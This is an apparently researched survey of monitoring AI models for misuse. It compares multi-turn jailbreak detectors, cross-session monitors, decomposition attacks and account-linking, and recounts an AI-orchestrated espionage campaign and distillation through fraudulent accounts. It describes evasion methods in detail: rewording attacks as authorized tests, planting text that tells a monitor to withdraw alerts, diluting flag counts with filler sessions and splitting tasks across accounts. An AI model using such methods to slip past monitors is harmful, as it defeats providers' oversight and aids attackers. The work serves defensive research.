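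Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. With 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that starts afresh each time reads the equivalent of 465 messages. It could read only the most recent messages, but Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that an attacker can then spread the attack over more messages than the monitor keeps. Their company's product instead keeps a running numerical record of the conversation and updates it with each message. They report that it has an F1 score of 0.84 on multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 0.67 for leading open monitors. However, the median jailbreak in their test had seven turns and the median innocent conversation had four, so a monitor that only raised its risk score with each turn would distinguish some of the jailbreaks from innocent conversations.

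*SpecGuard* (2026) reports that using evidence about the order of turns helped catch more attacks both by the midpoint of a conversation and by the end. Its monitor caught 98% of attacks on one dataset, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. That is a strong result for research, but 6.7% is 67 times the rate Anthropic allowed in its comparisons.

### Predicting where a conversation is heading

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether the course of a conversation reveals an attack before any harmful text appears. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and represented each message as a point and each conversation as a path. They trained simple classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed from features such as the length of the path and the timing of sudden jumps.

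The classifiers had an AUC of 0.991, mostly because they had learned to count turns. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. To remove this clue, the researchers kept only the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. About 22% of these were successful attacks. They then removed more turns from the end and compared a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with Llama Guard 4, a content classifier from Meta.

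| Turns kept | Llama Guard 4: recall | Precision | AUC | Logistic regression: recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 0.575 | 72.1% | 31.8% | 0.697 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 21.1% | 0.494 | 60.3% | 31.5% | 0.648 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 16.7% | 0.488 | 59.3% | 30.7% | 0.609 |

At six turns, the regression's recall was three times Llama Guard's, but the figures imply that it also flagged about half of the conversations, including 43% of the failed attacks. Llama Guard flagged about 12%, including 9% of the failed attacks. Llama Guard's recall was therefore about 2.6 times its false positive rate, compared with 1.7 times for the regression. A provider that can tolerate few false alarms might do better with Llama Guard at this length, even though the regression has the higher AUC.

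With two turns, Llama Guard did no better than chance. It checks for harmful content, and an escalating conversation contains little of that at the start. The regression still did somewhat better than chance.

All of these conversations were attacks, so the experiment did not test whether either monitor can distinguish an attack from an innocent chat. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count every jailbreak attempt as a positive case and others count only successful ones. Ozmen and Majumdar counted flagging a failed attack as an error, though most providers would want to know about failed attacks. The regression had also been trained on attacks of the same type against the same four models, and Llama Guard had not. Still, the experiment shows that the opening turns of a Crescendo attack contain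 some information about whether it will succeed.

Kramár and colleagues tested whether monitors could distinguish escalating cyberattack conversations from innocent security discussions that resembled them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the attacks and flagged 19.7% of the innocent discussions. The probe the researchers selected missed 26% and flagged 11%.

False alarms on ordinary conversations depend heavily on the monitor's threshold. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a conversation monitor flagged all 120 innocent chats in a sample when its threshold came from one dataset, but none of about 1,000 when the threshold came from another. A provider would have to set the threshold using its own traffic.

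### Three ways to read the same log

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether a monitor with a complete log does better than one that reads each session separately. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attack scenarios and 28 innocent ones, each involving an AI agent with a stated job and a list of prohibited actions. In one attack, a user asks about a company's data sources, has the agent summarize a configuration file, and then has it send the summary to an outside address, each in a separate session.

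Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, nearly all in separate sessions. About four of the messages belong to the attack, and the rest are ordinary work. Of the 28 innocent scenarios, 14 contain only ordinary work and 14 are hard cases that resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways:

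- The session reader judged one session at a time and flagged the scenario if it flagged any session.
- The full-log reader received all the messages in order and gave one verdict.
- The buffer reader received up to 50 selected messages. A filter compared each message with examples of text that fitted the agent's job, and kept those that differed enough from them.

Azarafrooz then had Claude Opus 4.7 reword the attacks to look like authorized work. Claude worked only on the 113 sessions that the session reader had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. It had to preserve details such as web addresses, file names and tool names. After the rewording, the session reader no longer flagged 90 of the sessions. The other 23 kept their original wording.

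| Reader | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, after rewording | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The session reader caught every original attack, but its false alarms make that result less impressive. It gave a separate verdict on every session, so one mistake was enough to flag an innocent scenario. The buffer reader had the fewest false alarms on the hard cases and the highest recall after rewording.

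### Where the readers disagreed

After the rewording, the session reader and the full-log reader caught almost the same number of attacks, but often different ones:

| | Full log caught it | Full log missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single session revealed it | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| No single session revealed it | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The full-log reader caught 5 of the 12 attacks that were invisible in single sessions. In these 5, details such as tool calls, user identifiers or lists of software packages formed a pattern across several sessions. But the full-log reader also missed 6 attacks that a single session revealed, even though that session was in the log.

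Flagging a scenario whenever either reader flagged it would have caught 19 attacks, the same number the buffer reader caught alone. It would also have flagged at least nine of the 14 hard innocent cases, because the session reader alone flagged nine.

These counts are small. The buffer reader and the full-log reader disagreed on eight reworded attacks, and the buffer reader caught seven of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The two readers also had different instructions, so the selection of messages may not explain all of the buffer reader's advantage. No attack scenario had as many as 50 messages, so the filter alone determined which ones the buffer reader saw, and the 50-message limit can't explain any of its advantage on the attacks.

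The comparison after rewording also put the session reader at a disadvantage, because Opus kept revising each session until that reader passed it or the attempts ran out. The full-log reader's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative, since nobody had tuned the wording against it. But Claude models did all the judging and rewording, and the same text might have less effect on another company's model. The paper's text states in places that the rewording hid 14 attacks from the session reader, but its results show 12.

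Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, a security startup that publishes a plugin with a similar filter. The benchmark is, as Azarafrooz acknowledges, too small to measure any one reader precisely. It gives stronger evidence that a full log can hurt a monitor's performance than of how often this happens.

### Dilution by innocent text

Before any rewording, the full-log reader missed three attacks that the session reader caught. The longest log took up less than 15% of the text the model could accept, so the software had not cut anything off. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that the volume of ordinary work made the suspicious messages seem unimportant. After the filter removed some of that work, the buffer reader caught two of the three attacks.

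Some of the monitors that Kramár and colleagues tested likewise missed far more attacks in long prompts than in short ones. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding one harmless, irrelevant document changed some verdicts from the language-model guardrails in its tests. A document that short cannot hide much evidence, so extra text must also affect verdicts in ways that don't depend on its length.

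### Claimed authorization

The reworded sessions described the attacks as scheduled tests, sanctioned red-team exercises or approved compliance rehearsals. They still contained the addresses and file names that could connect them, but both the session reader and the full-log reader often treated the attacks as authorized.

A long log can make such a story more convincing. If 20 sessions mention the same approved exercise, they seem to confirm one another, although the same attacker may have written them all. The provider needs to check the claim against something the attacker does not control, such as the company's own records.

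Monitors also misjudge what a user has authorized when nobody is trying to deceive them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

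### Text addressed to the monitor

Someone who expects a monitor to read the log can plant messages for the monitor in it. One session might claim that the previous ones were a security drill and ask the monitor to withdraw its alert. An attacker can also split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions, so that it takes effect only when a monitor reads them together. A monitor that reads one session at a time never receives the whole instruction.

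Azarafrooz designed CSTM-Bench to include both methods. The benchmark counts an attack as missed if the monitor withdraws a correct alert because the attacker asked it to. The paper does not report separately how often each method worked.

Anthropic reduced this danger in Claude Code by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for its action, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach the classifier directly from the page. A separate probe checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads the results.

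When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. The company thinks shorter transcripts are easier to read and make the agent's account less likely to influence the decision. Removing the user's messages too made the classifier miss even fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

With this narrower view, if an agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation for better protection from planted text. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began using the system by default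 on August 14, 2026.

### How more evidence can lead to worse verdicts

An ideal monitor would not have these problems, because the data processing inequality guarantees that it can do at least as well with the full log as with any selection from it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) divides a real monitor's errors into those caused by evidence missing from the text, by knowledge the monitor lacks, and by evidence it could have used but did not. Adding text can reduce the errors from missing evidence and never increases them. But it can increase the errors from unused evidence, and the monitor gets worse if that increase is larger than the reduction.

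In Xu's main experiment, an assistant gave a user a personal detail, and monitors had to decide whether it had leaked from another customer's data. In some cases the leaked detail was obviously wrong, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these. Nine language models averaged 60.9% on a measure of accuracy that weights harmful and innocent cases equally, so guessing scores 50%.

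Xu then added one sentence instructing the monitors to check whether the detail was of the right kind. The average for the seven models tested with and without this instruction rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaked detail was just as plausible as the correct one, the text contained no evidence of the leak, so the instruction made no difference and the monitors stayed at chance.

In another test, Xu gave seven models a rule for spotting leaks and a second run of the same session for comparison. The sessions ranged from 2 to 64 turns. As they grew longer, two models got much worse, one by as much as 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed about the same or improved. The average across the seven fell smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern. A provider therefore has to test its own monitor on logs as long as those it will read in use.

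Filtering a log can discard evidence of an attack. In CSTM-Bench, the buffer reader missed one reworded attack that the full-log reader caught, in which a user switched identities between sessions. Azarafrooz attributes the miss to the filter, because the messages in which the user changed identity no longer stood out once Opus had softened the wording.

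## Harmful tasks split across one user's sessions

In a decomposition attack, a person divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, asks for each part separately, and combines the answers elsewhere. The person can open a new session for each part, so that the model has no memory of the others. A decomposition attack may never produce a harmful reply that a monitor could flag, whereas gradual escalation usually ends in one.

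Attackers already split harmful tasks into smaller steps. Azarafrooz recounts an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80% to 90% of a multi-stage intrusion. The attackers had passed the intrusion off to the agent as authorized security testing, and each step looked benign by itself.

### Mosaic prompts

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues gave requests of this kind the name "mosaic prompts". They write the forbidden text as

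*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a text that the provider permits and *S* is the structure that joins them. For a malicious program, the permitted texts might be functions that honest programs also use, and *S* would be the knowledge of how to connect them. A monitor that judges outputs singly finds, correctly, that every one is permitted. It has no access to *S*, which the user never has to type. Glukhov and colleagues cite a precedent from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person.

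The attacker has to know *S* and which permitted texts to ask for. For example, a user could get every letter of a forbidden text from a chatbot, but would already need to know the text to put the letters in order. Splitting a task therefore helps only if the parts contain something the user lacks and the user can combine them. Glukhov and colleagues think the practical risk varies too much from case to case for a general estimate. They recommend methods from computer security, such as access controls and monitoring of users, because better classifiers of single texts would not solve the problem.

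### Safe answers that add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, developed the idea into a theory of how information leaks through safe answers. Someone who uses a jailbreak wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so a provider can measure success by counting such texts. Someone who splits a task wants to learn something, and may learn it without a single forbidden text appearing. The researchers therefore measure how far the attacker's beliefs move. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a harmful question before using the model, and *p*′ the probability afterward. The leakage is

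*p*′ log(*p*′/*p*)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. An attacker whose confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90% gains 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. An attacker who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but gains only about 0.03 bits because they still have almost no idea which answer is right.

Suppose a provider could guarantee that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Under Theorem 5.3, *k* answers then leak at most *k*ε, plus an amount that depends on how the answers relate to one another. If ε is 0.01 bits, 500 answers could leak 5 bits even without the extra amount, which is enough to identify one of 32 equally likely options. So a limit on each answer limits the total only if the provider also limits the number of answers.

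Pieces can reveal more in combination than they do separately. In the one-time pad, the key and the encoded message each reveal nothing about the original message on their own, so ε is 0, but anyone who has both can read the whole message.

To cap the total, a provider has to put less information into each answer as it allows more questions, and honest users receive the same answers. Under Theorem 5.4, what an honest user can learn from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts: ε, the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question, and whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question.

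Such a limit barely affects a gardener who asks about roses. Someone who knew the fatal dose of a heart medicine would still know nothing about roses, so much uncertainty remains about the answer to the gardener's question, and the cap on what the gardener can learn is high. But when a toxicologist asks exactly what a poisoner would ask, any answer to one also answers the other. The toxicologist can then learn no more than ε, unless the reply steers the poisoner towards a harmless answer.

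Theorem 5.3 covers safeguards that treat each session separately. A provider that keeps the account history can also answer normally until the whole record looks suspicious.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

To measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker, researchers need tasks that the attacker could not finish by easier means. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore looked for questions that strong, guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models get wrong. In their pipeline, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, GPT-4.1 rewrote published multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology to make them more dangerous. From 4,800 candidates, the researchers kept only the 50 biology questions that Claude Sonnet models refused, that two weak models usually got wrong, and whose answers three capable models agreed on.

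In the attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B divides a question into parts, a strong model answers up to twelve of them, and the weak model uses the replies to choose an option. The researchers improved its splitting by training it on harmless questions. They compared the results with asking directly and with four jailbreaks:

| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question split into parts |
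|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped attackers most against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted the jailbreaks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a jailbreak would have worked better. Splitting lowered accuracy on the original, milder questions, which models answer directly, so its benefit came from avoiding refusals rather than from working in smaller steps.

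The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, whereas blind guessing would score about 25% if the questions have the usual four options. GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the parts, so many must still have looked suspicious. The benchmark has no independent answer key, and it counts an answer as correct if the three capable models agreed on it.

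The same tactic works on agents, which can carry out a plan as well as answer questions about it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. The researchers cleared the agent's history before each part, so the parts were connected only by what earlier ones had left in the simulated office's systems.

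Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks arrived in parts, these agents refused a part in only 6% to 17% of them, and their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, a small open model, refused 24% of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% when the tasks were split.

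Most failures on split tasks came from the agent's mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most 32% of failures with any agent. An 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed did not refuse any of the unsplit tasks, but it also failed to complete any. An attacker with only that model would therefore have good reason to split the work and send it to a stronger one.

### Judging each part alone

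Brown and colleagues tested whether a monitor that reads single prompts could recognize the parts of split questions. They used Llama Guard 3 to separate prompts derived from their 50 refused questions from prompts derived from the original questions, which models answer freely. Its AUC was 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The prompts from both sets of questions concerned hazardous biology, which makes this test harder than picking such prompts out of general traffic, but fair for a provider with many biologists among its customers.

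DecompBench gave single-prompt monitors even less evidence of harm. Three guard models judged about 97% of the task parts benign when they read each part alone. In a sample of 150 parts, human judgments matched the guards' verdicts 95% to 99% of the time, so the guards had mostly not missed anything in the wording. But some of the harmful detail was in files that one part created and a later part only referred to. A monitor that also read the agent's tool calls and the files would have more evidence.

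If flags were independent, a guard that flags 3% of individual parts would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks. Evidence this weak is useful only if the provider combines it across parts.

### Counting flags across an account

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of an innocent user's sessions and 6% of an attacker's. A single flag means little, so the provider counts flags over 100 sessions and acts on any account with six or more. An innocent user averages two flags and an attacker averages six. If flags fall independently and *p* is the chance that a session sets one off, the chance of reaching the threshold is

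1 − Σ C(100, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to 5

where C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sessions out of 100. This comes to about 56% for an attacker and 1.5% for an innocent user. One session makes an attacker three times as likely as an innocent user to be flagged, and 100 sessions make it about 36 times.

The provider may still be unable to act firmly on the result. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, the rule flags about 28 innocent accounts for each attacker it catches. In practice, flags also cluster among certain users, so more than 1.5% of innocent users would probably reach six flags.

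An attacker can defeat the count by adding innocent sessions. With nine filler sessions for each attack session, the attacker's average flag rate falls to (6% + 9 × 2%) / 10, or 2.4%, close to an innocent user's 2%. The six-flag rule then catches only about 3% of attackers.

With filler, an attacker must run 1,000 sessions in all to complete 100 attack sessions, but counting flags over more sessions restores little of the provider's lost ability to detect attackers. If the provider waits for 1,000 sessions and acts at 31 flags, it still catches only about 9% of attackers and wrongly flags about 1.3% of innocent users.

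Short attacks are a bigger problem for this method. The average DecompBench task has six parts, so it takes six sessions. At a flag rate of 6%, six sessions produce an average of 0.36 flags. Counting flags can catch a persistent attacker, but someone who needs only six answers will almost never reach the threshold.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Counting flagged prompts discards their text. Brown and colleagues tried keeping the text, because the parts of a harmful task may fit together in a way that six false alarms would not.

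The simplest version of the monitor gives a classifier the user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. A user can easily defeat it by sending enough innocent prompts to push the harmful ones out of the window. The next version keeps a buffer for each user of the 30 prompts with the highest harm scores, however old they are. With each new query, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. If it decides they are, the provider refuses their later requests.

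In tests on histories of 10 to 400 prompts, the buffer raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at judging a collection of them, which suggests that connecting the parts of a task takes more general ability than recognizing a suspicious sentence.

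Filler also weakens the buffer, though less directly. Brown and colleagues found that as they increased the share of innocent prompts, false positives rose significantly for every classifier they tried. The per-prompt scores suggest that innocent prompts push harmful ones out of the buffer. At an AUC of 0.76, an innocent prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so in a history with 380 filler prompts, an average of about 91 would outscore any given harmful prompt. The buffer has room for only 30. This calculation assumes filler on similar subjects, as in the experiment. Filler about recipes would displace far fewer harmful prompts, because it would score too low to enter the buffer.

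### Recording what the user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect of separate sessions by delivering the same split tasks in three ways. The study used nine models and two tasks, one involving online fraud and one an improvised weapon. Across 1,080 runs, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on the task's checklist, so some successes were far from complete.

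Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts moved further apart. But splitting did not meaningfully help with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The experiment shows that separate sessions can help an attacker, but two tasks are too few to establish how often.

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record of what each account has obtained:

1. Experts break each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires, such as a particular piece of software or knowledge.
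2. A language model reads the assistant's outputs from a session, without the user's prompts, and marks each capability as 1 if the outputs supply it and 0 if they don't.
3. The system joins the marks from all the account's sessions. A capability counts as 1 in the account's record if it was 1 in any session, an operation known as a bitwise OR.
4. The system flags the account when the record contains a set share of the capabilities for any attack on the list.

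Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, and an account's record has one bit for each. If one session supplies the first capability (1000) and another supplies the third (0010), the record becomes 1010, or two capabilities out of four. A filler session (0000) doesn't change the record, and neither does another session that supplies the first capability. Filler lowered the attacker's average in the counting example, but this record doesn't use an average.

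Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and one that read a compressed history, made up of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. The innocent cases were a mixture of WildChat conversations and attack attempts that had failed. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | Innocent cases flagged |
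|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 | 44.6% | 3 of 168 |
| Compressed history | 121 of 168 | 72.0% | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 75.0% | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement came from combining sessions, rather than from the method used to combine them. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history did, which is too few to show that it is better.

Another test shows roughly how noisy these figures are. The researchers repeated one session's messages up to 25 times to fill the compressed history with copies. The compressed detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, but rose as high as 71% along the way. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%. Repetition cannot remove a capability from Magnet's record, so its recall presumably varied because the language model marked the same sessions differently on different runs. That 11-point range is several times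 the three-point gap between the two detectors in the main comparison.

Six false alarms in 168 innocent cases is a rate of 3.6%. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, about one flag in 480 would be correct, so the flags would be useful only for choosing accounts to review more closely.

Magnet also depends on lists that experts write in advance, so, like antivirus software that looks for known signatures, it will miss an attack that nobody has broken down into capabilities. Both test attacks were of kinds the experts had anticipated. Isak and Dressman suggest that future systems might propose new lists automatically.

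Because the record never shrinks, ordinary work can fill it too. A web developer who builds login pages and automated emails for different clients may eventually accumulate several of the capabilities on a fraud list. A shared account's record would fill faster, since each end user might add a capability.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues examined how well a perfect record of this kind could work in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). They assembled 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor that knew exactly which answers the attacker would combine could stop every attack by blocking only the request that completed a task. It would block no innocent requests, because no innocent user in the test collected all the pieces of a harmful task.

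The researchers then tested a monitor that kept a single record for all users together, still with perfect knowledge of what each answer provided. It had to block about 22% of innocent requests to stop every attack. Even when a provider knows what an answer provides, it may not know which person is combining that answer with others. Account identifiers reveal this only if each person has a single account of their own, and an attacker can use several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard monitor caught tasks split over many accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

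### Intent in prompts or capability in outputs

Researchers disagree about which text such a record should hold. Azarafrooz, whose filtered buffer did best on reworded attacks in CSTM-Bench, argues for tracking intent in prompts. The attacker's goal shapes the prompts, the prompts shape the agent's actions, and those actions shape the log. By the data processing inequality, no step can add information about the goal, so the log cannot contain more information about it than the prompts do. Prompts also arrive first, when the provider can still prevent the harm.

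Isak and Dressman reply that attackers choose their own prompts. A user can describe almost any request as research for a class project, and a detector that relies on stated intent fails once the user finds a description that passes. A capability is harder to disguise because the user needs the model to supply it.

The inequality is sound, but it doesn't fully support Azarafrooz's argument. It only compares prompts with what follows from them. A careful attacker can write prompts that contain almost no information about the goal, so the prompts may be useless even when they are the best evidence of intent.

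The inequality also concerns what the attacker wants, but a provider may need to know what the attacker has received. If the model refuses a request in one session and grants the same request in another, only the outputs differ. Magnet's record would contain the capability only for the session in which the model granted the request.

Tracking the capabilities a user obtains cannot distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner, because both obtain the same thing. It can also be hard to tell when a user's collected capabilities have become dangerous. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, five of eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the listed capabilities from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But when the researchers asked a language model whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task, its AUC was 0.76, and catching every complete set would have meant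 a false positive rate of 48%. These methods read requests, so a detector that reads outputs might do better.

The comparison in *Magnet* does not settle the dispute. Isak and Dressman based their compressed-history detector on Azarafrooz's buffer, but they selected messages that resembled known attacks, whereas Azarafrooz selected messages that differed from the agent's normal work. The detectors also differed in how they reached a verdict. A clean test would change only whether the detector read prompts or outputs.

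*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides some evidence from single conversations. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include split tasks and instructions planted in an agent's tool results. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on planted instructions, which is close to guessing. The user has no harmful intent in those cases, so the result favours judging actions when the threat comes from a third party. It is weaker evidence about users who split their own tasks.

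Pramod and colleagues also measured when each monitor raised its first flag, and gave credit only if the flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was completed. For split tasks, this window was typically ten messages long, and every monitor did poorly at flagging within it. Flagging too early interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and flagging too late doesn't recover data that has already been sent out. A high AUC on complete transcripts therefore doesn't mean that a monitor would have stopped the attack.

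Isak and Dressman would keep intent and capability as separate signals so that a provider could set a different threshold for each. Magnet reads only outputs, so like other completion monitors, it can miss short answers that can't be understood without the question.

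## Misuse spread over many accounts

An account history reveals a split task only if all the parts went through one account. The rule that acts on six flags in 100 sessions can never catch someone who spreads those sessions over 20 accounts, because each account has only five sessions. A record of the capabilities each account has obtained fails in the same way if the attacker obtains each one through a different account.

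A provider can try to work out which accounts belong to the same person or group. It can also compare requests from all its users without knowing who owns which account.

### Linking accounts to one owner

Accounts leave traces apart from the text of their conversations, and people who run many accounts often reuse something. But innocent accounts can share the same traces:

| Shared trace | Innocent accounts that may share it |
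|---|---|
| Payment card | A family, or a company that pays for its staff |
| Device | Visitors to a library or pupils at a school |
| Network address | Everyone in one office |
| Timing of requests | Students with the same deadline |
| Similar text | People who use the same app or template |

Many innocent accounts will match by chance because a provider has so many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If an innocent pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trace, about 500,000 innocent pairs will share one. Requiring a second match that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a coincidence would reduce this to about 500, but only if the two traces are independent. They often aren't, since a family that shares a card probably shares a network address too.

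Providers can also use these traces to limit how many accounts a person opens. In early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting the number of paid accounts per device and per payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report. Days later, many users complained that OpenAI had banned them. Shared accounts were among the most affected, but some users said they had used only their own account and had never shared it. When the report came out, OpenAI had not explained the bans, so outsiders could not tell how many were mistakes.

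### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says a few of the intrusions succeeded.

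The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. It divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. The agents did not receive the wider plan, and the operators claimed to work for real security firms carrying out defensive tests. The framework tracked progress and combined the results of different sessions.

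Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the targets. They used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Brown and colleagues describe the investigation as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", but Anthropic has not published how it joined the sessions or how many accounts the attackers held. The case is therefore better evidence that attackers split work across sessions than that using separate accounts delayed detection.

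Anthropic describes some patterns that no single request would show. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second, and corrected this the next day.) Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which indicated that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic used these patterns to estimate how much of the work the AI had done without human help. They would be weak evidence of spying, because a coding agent doing legitimate work can also work quickly and read large files.

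Even a complete record might not have shown whether the work was authorized. A real security firm could test 30 clients in the same way, and its sessions would look much like the attackers'. To find out, a provider would have to ask the organizations being tested whether they had hired anyone.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic prohibits others from doing it with Claude without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was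 reporting much larger campaigns:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
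| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The February figures average about 690 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could easily produce. The prompts could also look ordinary. Anthropic published an example, modelled on many real ones, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Nothing in that prompt would justify a monitor flagging it. The copying became apparent because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all targeting one narrow ability.

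Other evidence connected the accounts and pointed to their owners. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used different types of accounts, which made them harder to connect, but request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

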